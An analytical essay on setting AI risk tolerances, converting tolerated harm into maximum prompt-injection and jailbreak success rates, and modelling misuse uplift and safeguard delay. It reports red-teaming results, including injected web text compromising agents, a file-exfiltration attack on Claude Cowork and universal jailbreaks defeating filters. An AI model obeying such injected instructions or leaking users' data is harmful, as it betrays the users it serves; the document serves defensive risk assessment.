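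Equal shares are simple, but they are not necessarily right. A regulator could allow a larger share of the risk to a developer with more users, or to threats that are expensive to reduce. It would also have to plan for new developers, because a sixth would reduce each company's share from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000.

Dividing the budget too finely also has a drawback, because a low risk from one danger can't offset a higher risk from another. Koessler and colleagues report that US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast separately, each to 30 in a million. Regulators then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but a launch with almost no toxic risk could now have a little more risk from debris.

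The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A developer that counted only the harm occurring within the year would leave out most of what its model might contribute to such an attack. One solution is to count the harm that results from a year of deployment, whenever it occurs.

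AI companies have barely begun this work. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company frameworks judge risks one at a time and often have no method for adding them up. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or whether a developer could compensate for it by reducing another.

### Should the tolerance be a number?

Koessler and colleagues call tolerances of this kind "risk thresholds" and think AI companies should start experimenting with them. Their main argument is that a risk threshold refers directly to harm, whereas a limit on a model's capabilities may restrict something harmless. A numerical tolerance also puts different threats in the same units. Without it, a company could unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone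 would reveal this, but a company that exceeds a threshold also has to respond. Because the threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it need not become outdated when better ones appear.

Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Suppose a company tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 and estimates its risk at 1 in 30,000, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The real risk could then be anything from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000. A strict rule would allow the release, although the risk might be more than three times the limit. They respond that estimates can improve as developers collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, and that thresholds should have a smaller role until then.

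A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into steps and asking a different assessor to estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to bias the result, but it doesn't help if all the assessors are biased in the same direction. If each of the five gives half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true risk. Using outside assessors, which Koessler and colleagues also recommend, is therefore at least as important as dividing the risk into steps.

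Others object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so its developers can't foresee every use or take responsibility for it. Koessler and colleagues reply that this problem already arises in criminal and civil law, where causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators would need to specify which harms count. The case for counting a harm is strongest when a single event could hurt many people and no other company between the developer and the user could be held responsible.

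Choosing a number means deciding how much a human life is worth, or how much weight future generations deserve, and people will not agree. This is the last objection to choosing one, but companies already make such decisions implicitly every time they release a model, and leaving the number out only makes those decisions harder to see.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Risk thresholds would be most important for setting the capability thresholds that most company frameworks rely on. A company would first choose its tolerated risk, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that tolerance without added safeguards. Other considerations, such as expert judgement and the principle of having several independent safeguards, would also affect the capability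 threshold it set.

This is a sensible response to poor estimates, and the FAA likewise treats a calculated probability as only part of the evidence. But Koessler and colleagues leave companies a lot of freedom. A company could find that a capability threshold permits too much risk and still keep it, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. A company under commercial pressure can usually find one of these reasons. They also make a firmer suggestion, that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The estimate would still not decide whether to release, but the company could not disregard it without telling the board or regulator.

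### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the tolerated level of risk, because most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not the company's customers or shareholders. In aviation, for example, the FAA rather than the manufacturers sets the accepted frequency of catastrophic failures.

Experts on AI are less sure that governments should decide alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 to rate statements about thresholds of all kinds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

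| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Companies set most existing tolerances themselves, an approach rated near the bottom of this table. The rating is probably low because the experts also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within them (1.44). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), but strongly agreed that it should lead to further scrutiny (1.49). This fits the advice to let thresholds inform decisions.

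The neutral rating for governments and companies together is more surprising. In the questionnaire's example, governments set the outer limits and companies set their own thresholds within them. This resembles British nuclear regulation, where ONR publishes its levels and each operator chooses its own measures of risk and argues its own case. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

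The experts moderately supported input from the general public (0.66), though some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That doubt applies to estimating risk, which requires expertise, but much less to deciding how much risk to tolerate. Someone who knows nothing about language models can still have a considered view on whether a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster is too high. Layfield made the same point about nuclear power in 1986.

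So far, official rules for AI mostly let companies choose the level of risk to tolerate. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets no common figure. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the Code calls for acceptance criteria with a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get round. Companies must also justify going ahead with a release. But they may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", and the Code's example of a numerical estimate uses placeholders, "X-Y%" for the probability and "X-Y EUR" for the damage.

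The US standards agency NIST recommends in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework that organisations define their risk tolerances. According to Koessler and colleagues, the framework offers little guidance on how to do so.

Even a regulator with full authority to choose a risk tolerance would need companies' data to check whether a model stays within that tolerance, though not to choose it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might want to misuse those models and where society is vulnerable.

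## Working back from tolerated risk to a maximum attack success rate

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of indicator to connect a tolerated level of harm, such as "one serious loss a year", to a test result, such as "1% of attacks succeed". A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the attack success rate or the number of jailbroken interactions per month.

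Campos and colleagues relate the risk tolerance and the two indicators so that any two determine the third. Once a developer has set its risk tolerance and measured how dangerous its model is, it can work out the weakest acceptable safeguards. A lower attack success rate means stronger safeguards, so this minimum standard becomes a maximum attack success rate. If the developer can't meet it, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it can. They also expect developers to work in the other direction. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so a developer often has to take its safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities instead.

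Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label as fictional, of a model that scores 60% on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that also appeared in xAI's draft framework. The developer must then maintain "cyber security level 3", a standard of protection against theft of the model, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The original says damages "below $500M", presumably a slip.) The example contains all three parts of the relationship but no calculation, and it would be just as plausible with a score of 40% or with security level 4. They admit in a footnote that establishing such links "remains challenging" with current methods. To convert a hacking score into a dollar amount of damage, someone has to estimate how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack and how much the model would help them.

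Prompt injection is an easier case because there are fewer quantities to guess. The failure happens inside the developer's own product, so the developer knows how many tasks its agent carries out and what the agent can do with a user's data and accounts. It can also test how often an attack succeeds.

### The basic formula

For prompt injection, the formula for expected harm can be split into five quantities:

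expected harm per year = uses per year × share of uses attacked × attack success rate × share of successes that cause harm × harm per case

Setting the expected harm equal to the tolerated harm and solving for the success rate gives the sufficiency threshold:

maximum attack success rate = tolerated harm per year / (uses per year × share attacked × share of successes that cause harm × harm per case)

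The maximum attack success rate is the harm the developer tolerates divided by the harm that would occur if every attack succeeded. If every attack succeeding would cause $10 million of harm a year and the developer tolerates $100,000 a year, at most 1% of attacks may succeed.

All figures in this example are invented. An agent carries out 100 million tasks a year and is attacked in 1 of every 100,000, so it faces 1,000 attacks a year. One successful attack in 10 causes a serious loss, such as an emptied bank account. If every attack succeeded, there would be 100 serious losses a year. The developer tolerates one a year, so the maximum attack success rate is 1/100, or 1%. (The tolerance counts losses rather than dollars, so the harm per case is one loss.) If usage grows to a billion tasks a year, the maximum falls to 0.1%, even though the model and the kinds of attack are the same.

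This maximum applies to actual use. If test attacks succeed twice as often as real ones, the developer could accept a 2% success rate in the test. If they succeed half as often, the developer could accept only 0.5%.

One loss a year is also only an average. If losses occur independently, about one year in three would have none and about one in four would have two or more. A stricter developer might tolerate only a 1-in-100 chance per year of any serious loss. The average would then have to be about 0.01 losses a year, and the maximum attack success rate would fall by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%.

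Losses from prompt injection may well not be independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Suppose the 1,000 attacks in the example come from 10 web pages, each visited by 100 agents, and that a page works either on all of its visitors or on none. With a 1% success rate, the average is still one serious loss a year, but the losses would arrive about ten at a time, roughly once a decade. A developer that considers one large accident worse than many small ones would need a lower rate, or a way to take its agents offline after the first few reports.

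### Which inputs matter most

Because the formula multiplies its inputs together, overestimating any one of them by a factor of ten makes the threshold ten times too strict, and underestimating it by the same factor makes the threshold ten times too loose. In practice, the inputs that matter most are therefore the ones whose estimates could be furthest off. The table varies one input of the example at a time, over ranges that are again invented.

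| Input | Plausible range | Maximum attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 90 million to 110 million | 1.1% to 0.9% |
| Share of successes that cause a serious loss | 1 in 30 to 1 in 3 | 3% to 0.3% |
| Share of tasks attacked | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10% to 0.1% |
| All three together | Most to least favourable | 33% to 0.03% |

The company's own records show the number of tasks, so the estimate of it hardly matters. The share of tasks attacked has the largest effect on the result, and tests of a model can't measure it because the testers supply the attacks.

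A developer can use its safeguards to roughly estimate the number of attacks. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls probes, which inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. If such a filter flags 900 real attacks a year and catches 90% of them, there were about 1,000. But the 90% has to come from a test with known attacks. The filter may miss a much larger share of unfamiliar ones, so the estimate would be too low when attackers had found a new method.

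The share of tasks attacked also changes over time. Criminals have more reason to plant instructions on web pages when more agents read those pages and can do more with people's money. For this reason, Campos and colleagues recommend tracking indicators outside the company, such as increased use of language models in cybercrime. A developer that calculates its threshold only once, when its agent is new and attackers haven't noticed it, will probably set it too loosely.

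With a range this wide, putting only the middle estimate into the formula underestimates the risk. Suppose the developer considers attack shares of 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. These correspond to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attacks a year, with an average of 3,700. Expected harm depends on the average, which lowers the maximum success rate from 1% to about 0.27%. Most of that average comes from the worst case, so evidence that ruled it out would raise the maximum success rate more than a better estimate of the other two would.

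### Limiting what the agent can do

A developer whose agent exceeds the maximum attack success rate can make the model more resistant or take permissions away from the agent. Removing permissions can reduce the share of successful attacks that cause harm, or the harm per case. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act on the user's behalf, because an attacker can then steal information or trigger actions that the user never approved. Restricting access to private data leaves less to steal, while limiting the agent's ability to act makes it harder for an attacker to get anything out.

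The next table applies the formula to different products. Again, the figures are illustrative, and each product has a tolerance of one serious loss a year. (In reality each would receive its own risk budget.)

| Product | Attacks per year | Successes that cause a serious loss | Maximum attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads private email, sends messages and makes payments | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1% |
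| The same agent with ten times as many tasks | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| The original agent, but a person approves every payment and outgoing message | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| Agent that only summarises public web pages | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the developer would stay within its tolerance even if every attack succeeded. The agent would still write misleading summaries, which may call for a separate tolerance, but attackers could rarely use it to cause a serious loss. Moving from the first row to the third loosens the threshold tenfold and may be much easier than making the model ten times as resistant.

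The numbers in the third column need evidence too. Requiring approval helps only if people read what they approve, and someone who sees fifty requests a day may stop reading them. Technical restrictions can also have gaps. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that days after Anthropic launched its agent Claude Cowork, researchers at PromptArmor found a way to steal users' confidential files despite the restrictions on where the agent could send data. The attack worked on two Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable. A developer who assumed those restrictions made theft almost impossible would have set far too loose a threshold. Red teamers should therefore test both how often an injection succeeds and how often a successful injection leads to loss.

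Restrictions also make an agent less useful. An agent that asks before every payment saves its user less time, and one that can't read private email can't answer it. Whether restrictions are worth this loss depends on how much a more resistant model would cost. The formula doesn't include that cost, but the developer can use it to calculate how much less resistant the model could be with the restrictions in place.

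### One model, several success rates

The measured attack success rate, like the threshold, varies from product to product. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is an extreme case. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

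A rate of 17.8% would be far too high for the first three products in the table but acceptable for the fourth, so whether Opus 4.6 is safe enough depends on the product.

Averaging attack success rates over products can understate the risk. Suppose 90% of a model's tasks are coding tasks, with an attack success rate of 0%, and 10% use a graphical interface, with a rate of 17.8%. The average over all tasks is 1.8%. But attackers choose where to attack, and if they attack only the graphical interface, 17.8% of their attacks will succeed. The formula should use the average over attacks, which may be much closer to the rate for the weakest product than to the average over ordinary use.

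### Attackers who try again

So far, each attack has counted as a single attempt. That fits an attacker who plants the same text on many web pages and waits for agents to read it. Other attackers choose one target and keep trying. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a state that tries thousands of variations on a single target.

For a persistent attacker, the relevant rate is the success rate per campaign. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over a campaign of 100. If the 1,000 attacks in the example were campaigns of 100 attempts each, about 630 would succeed against a model with a 1% rate per attempt. With one success in 10 causing a serious loss, the developer would face about 63 serious losses a year instead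 of one.

To keep the rate per campaign at 1%, the developer has to solve the formula for p:

maximum rate per attempt = 1 − (1 − maximum rate per campaign)^(1/k)

If an attacker makes 100 attempts per campaign and the tolerated chance of a successful campaign is 1%, the maximum success rate per attempt is about 0.01%. The limit per attempt is lower because a single success is enough for the campaign to succeed.

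Stopping attackers early is an alternative, since each new attempt risks detection. A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a chance d that the developer notices and blocks the attacker for good. An attacker who would otherwise never give up then succeeds with probability

p / (p + d − p × d)

With p at 1% and d at 20% (both illustrative), the attacker succeeds 4.8% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. To lower this to 1%, the developer needs a rate of about 0.2% per attempt instead of 0.01%. The benefit is smaller if attackers can return under a new name. For instructions planted on web pages, the developer may also struggle to tell which attempts come from the same person.

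Counting attempts also leaves out how much work each one takes, and for some threats the attacker's effort is a better measure than the number of attempts.

### Testing the independence assumption

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far the formula for repeated attempts can be from reality. Gray Swan, a security company, tested the model on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which includes attacks on agents that use tools. As The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, 4.7% of attacks succeeded with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the benchmark results appear only in charts. (VentureBeat described these three figures as coding results, but the coding test was a separate one with much lower rates.)

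If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is only slightly too high, but the prediction for a hundred is too high by 36 percentage points.

The likely explanation is again that scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on scenarios where the model resists well or can't be broken at all. The table compares the reported figures with three invented patterns, the first of which assumes independence.

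| Attempts | Reported | Every scenario: 4.7% per attempt | 63% of scenarios: 7.5% per attempt; the rest: never | 59% of scenarios: 7.9% per attempt; the rest: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | Not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

Both of the patterns with two kinds of scenario match the three published figures to within about half a percentage point. But with another 900 attempts, the attacker's success rate stays unchanged in one pattern and rises to 85% in the other. A developer worried about campaigns of 1,000 attempts therefore can't derive the success rate from the published figures.

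Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method for extending such results. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, this leads to:

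attack success rate over N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β, and C × N^(−α) is the share of requests for which all N attempts fail. When many requests have almost no chance of success, α is small and this share shrinks slowly. With an α of 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share to about 40% of its previous value. If 100 attempts all failed on half of the requests, 1,000 attempts would all fail on about a fifth of them.

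Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler prediction method. They also found that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A tester who keeps only the method that does best on a single attempt could therefore miss the one most likely to succeed for a persistent attacker.

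Their method needs the number of successes for each request, which developers rarely publish, and predictions from averages alone can be poor. A Beta distribution that matches the first two figures for Opus 4.5 predicts a success rate of about 85% at a hundred attempts, well above the reported 63%. The method also assumes that no request is completely safe, so its predictions always approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values describe one set of requests under one combination of attack method, model and judge, so the developer has to measure again if any of these changes.

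### When the assumption is safe and when it isn't

Because scenarios differ, the independence formula can err in either direction. It overestimates the rate per campaign when a developer calculates it from the average rate per attempt, as with the 99% for Opus 4.5, but that error is on the safe side. The reverse calculation underestimates the rate per attempt, which is dangerous. From a success rate of 63% over 100 attempts, the formula gives 1% per attempt, when the reported rate was 4.7%. A developer who used that 1% to judge the risk from attackers who try only once would underestimate the number of successes almost fivefold.

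Even the first error is on the safe side only if attackers don't learn from their failures. An attacker who improves with each attempt could succeed more often than the formula predicts. Anthropic tested this in coding environments with a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks over 200 attempts. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. If the attempts were independent, the rates with 200 would be about 45% and 75%, so differences between scenarios seem to have lowered the success rate more than the attacker's learning raised it. This is reassuring, though a human expert may learn faster than the tool.

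OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows this gap too, so it isn't limited to Claude. On a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and other partners, attacks on the model succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen. If the attempts were independent, the rate with fifteen would have been 38%.

The safest course is to measure the rate per campaign directly, with as many attempts as the attacker has in the threat model and enough scenarios for a reliable result. A developer that expects both kinds of attacker must meet two thresholds, one per attempt and one per campaign. Results for Claude Opus 5 show why one rate can't be substituted for the other. In tests with extended thinking but without additional safeguards, the success rate per attempt was almost the same for coding (0.56%) and for using a computer through its graphical interface (0.54%). Within 200 attempts,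 however, the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios.

The computer-use average of 0.54% looks better, but all of the successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If most users gave the agent tasks like that one, a product with a 1% threshold would exceed it more than sevenfold, even though the average appears to meet it. Even if such tasks were rare, attackers might seek them out. A developer could investigate why the scenario is so vulnerable and, until it knows, require a person's approval whenever the agent does that kind of task.

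## Estimating misuse risk from attacker effort and benchmark scores

For some threats, a developer can learn very little from an attack success rate, however carefully testers measure it. A single prompt injection can empty a bank account, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack needs many answers from an AI system over weeks or months, and will probably fail even with all of them. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, such a person might give up if each attempt takes a day, but would barely notice the failures if each takes ten seconds.

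Developers can estimate misuse risk by measuring how much time attackers must spend getting past the safeguards. They can also ask experts how much more likely an attack becomes once a model reaches a certain benchmark score.

### Measuring safeguards in attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would be a real help to a malicious novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters both requests and answers, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also checks users' identities, so that banned people can't easily return, and pays for reports of jailbreaks.

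To test the safeguards, threat experts write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would make. Red teamers try to get the assistant to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). Each tester's results form a curve relating hours spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded hours. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks to measure how long a ban would delay an attacker.

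The curve is one input to what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from access to an AI system.

| Input | Symbol | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | a | Threat experts |
| Harm per successful attempt | D | Threat experts |
| Time an attacker will invest | T, with probability density f(t) | Threat experts |
| Chance of success after time t without AI | p_none(t) | Threat experts |
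| The same with the unprotected assistant | p_pre(t) | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Requests an attacker makes per week to the unprotected assistant | Q | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | E(r) | Red team |

The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. For the risk without AI, the developer uses p_none. (The printed equation has p_pre there, evidently a misprint.) For the risk with the protected assistant it uses p_post, and the difference between the two risks is the uplift:

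U = R_post − R_none

Nobody measures p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from the other inputs:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With the unprotected assistant, r requests take an attacker r/Q weeks. The safeguards add E(r) weeks, so the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) weeks to reach the same probability of success. For example, if 30 requests would take two weeks without safeguards and the safeguards add six, the attacker needs eight weeks to be as likely to succeed as they would have been after two.

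### From tolerated deaths to weeks of delay

All figures in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and each spends 10 weeks on it. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success. With AI, the chance is 0.1% for every productive week, meaning a week's worth of time spent on the attack itself rather than on getting past safeguards.

Without AI, the expected harm is 10 × 10,000 × 0.1%, or 100 deaths a year. The developer tolerates an increase of 50, so the total can be at most 150, which corresponds to a success chance of 0.15%. An attacker reaches 0.15% after 1.5 productive weeks, so the safeguards must take up at least 8.5 of the 10 weeks.

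| Weeks lost to safeguards | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 500 | 400 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 200 | 100 |
| 8.5 | 0.15% | 150 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 100 | 0 |

Safeguards that waste half of an attacker's time may sound strong, but here they leave an increase eight times the tolerance.

The sufficiency threshold in this example is a length of time, which the developer can convert into an attack success rate if it knows how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, or 15 in a five-day week. In 1.5 productive weeks, the attacker would use about 22 answers. For the searching to take up 8.5 weeks (340 working hours), each answer has to take about 15 hours to find. If an attempt takes five minutes, at most 1 in 180 may succeed, a rate of about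 0.55%. If bans raise the average time per attempt to an hour, the rate can be as high as 6.6%. A developer could therefore meet the same tolerance by making its model more resistant to attack or by making each failed attempt take longer.

This conversion only works if the attacker has to search afresh for each answer. A universal jailbreak is a simple method that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards, so the attacker only has to find it once. Suppose half of the attackers give up after 5 weeks and half after 15, which still averages 10, and nobody does worse with AI than without it. If getting past the safeguards takes 85% of every week, the increase is about 63 deaths a year. If attackers instead spend their first 8.5 weeks finding a universal jailbreak, those who give up after 5 weeks never find one, but the others have 6.5 productive weeks left, and the increase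 is 275 deaths a year. For this reason, the developer in the paper retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

The number of deaths per success is probably the hardest input to estimate, but a large error in it doesn't always matter. If a success would kill 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the safeguards need to take up only 4 weeks of a novice's time. If it would kill 100,000, they need to take up 8.95 weeks. The requirement never exceeds 9 weeks, because at that point using the assistant is no better than working without it. A developer that can show its safeguards take up more of novices' time than the assistant saves hardly needs the other estimates. Clymer and colleagues accept that experts could judge such clear cases without a quantitative model.

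### The safety case around the estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Here the main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Clymer and colleagues support it with the following claims:

- The assistant can raise this risk only by helping novices along the pathway that the developer has studied.
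- The risk from that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the developer maintains its safeguards and responds to new attacks in time.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

The claim about a single pathway is demanding, because the estimate leaves out the harm done if the assistant also helps skilled attackers or opens a route nobody tested. For risks with many possible routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get answered. If users can't get even those past the safeguards, they probably can't get the rest past them.

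The developer also tries to overestimate the risk. It hires testers who are better at jailbreaking than a typical novice, pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think all can be made conservative:

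- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attack takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

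The assumption of a fixed number of attempts looks like the most dangerous of these, because a capable assistant could tempt people to attack who otherwise wouldn't. If the number of attempts in the example doubled to 20, there would be 200 expected deaths a year even if the assistant helped none of the attackers. That is an increase of 100, twice the tolerance, and delaying attackers would not reduce it unless the delay also discouraged the newcomers. A cautious developer could assume more attempts with the assistant than without it.

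Clymer and colleagues describe their approach as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They rely on expert assessment as evidence that the requests are representative, the assumptions are conservative and the inputs are cautious enough. The red team's measurements add new information, but estimating the number of deaths from them is still a matter of judgement.

### How quickly a developer must respond

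After a release, many more people look for holes in the safeguards, and they may share what they find. The developer in the paper therefore keeps red-teaming the assistant and lets its testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the dark web. Anthropic reported similar measures in 2025, saying it paid substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks and hired contractors to watch public forums and black markets.

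If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but they checked it with a simulation in which novices begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards at a chosen moment. With their example inputs, the yearly rate of harm passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak. It took that long because attackers who were partway through an attempt still needed time to finish, even at the speed that the unprotected assistant allows.

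Other inputs could give a very different delay. Suppose in the example above the safeguards take up nine-tenths of an attacker's week, so that AI adds no deaths, and then a universal jailbreak makes every hour productive. The success chance of people just finishing their attempts would pass 0.15% after four days. A month without safeguards would eventually add about 75 expected deaths, more than the tolerance for the whole year. But if the assistant gave no advantage until an attacker had put in eight productive weeks, the success chance would stay below the threshold for nearly eight weeks, and restoring the safeguards within a month would be fast enough.

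The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

This part of the argument fails for fast harms. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, or with only a few requests, the damage could be done before the developer finished its repairs. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. Safeguards against them have to be strong enough on the day a new jailbreak appears, so the developer again needs a very low success rate per campaign, or has to withhold the capability from most users.

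In the safety case, the month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so a gap in safeguards can last much longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic ran contractor chats without these filters for eleven months. This was not the same as a universal jailbreak in general circulation, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public. Still, a developer that promises to respond within a month should also test how quickly it notices that a safeguard isn't working.

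### What a benchmark score says about an attack

The red team's curve shows how much the safeguards slow an attacker, but not how dangerous the unprotected model is. To estimate that danger, developers have benchmark scores, which they must convert into an attacker's chance of success. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this conversion for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a large company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers asked how likely the group was to succeed at the malware step.

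They chose five hacking tasks from Cybench and measured difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task its AI model could solve. The experts received a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert makes an estimate alone, sees and discusses the others' estimates, then revises their own. The organisers average the revised figures and don't press for a consensus. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including 5 for discussion. After the discussion, one expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%.

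The average estimates rose from 25% without AI to 30–35% with the models of the time, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. Models have improved so much since that the higher range is probably more relevant now.

The panel was very small. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The participants worked in two groups, which reached quite different conclusions:

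| Hardest task the model can solve, by fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A thought that a model able to solve hard technical problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B replied, in effect, that Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles whereas developing real malware involves many connected problems, and that using a model well is itself a rare skill.

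This disagreement would greatly affect a capability threshold. If a regulator tolerated 50% more successful attacks than before AI (an invented figure) and nothing else about the attack changed, the chance of success at the malware step could rise from 25% to 37.5% before exceeding the limit. Group A's estimates, on average, already put a model that solves the 42-minute task over that limit, while group B's put a model that solves the 244-minute task well within it.

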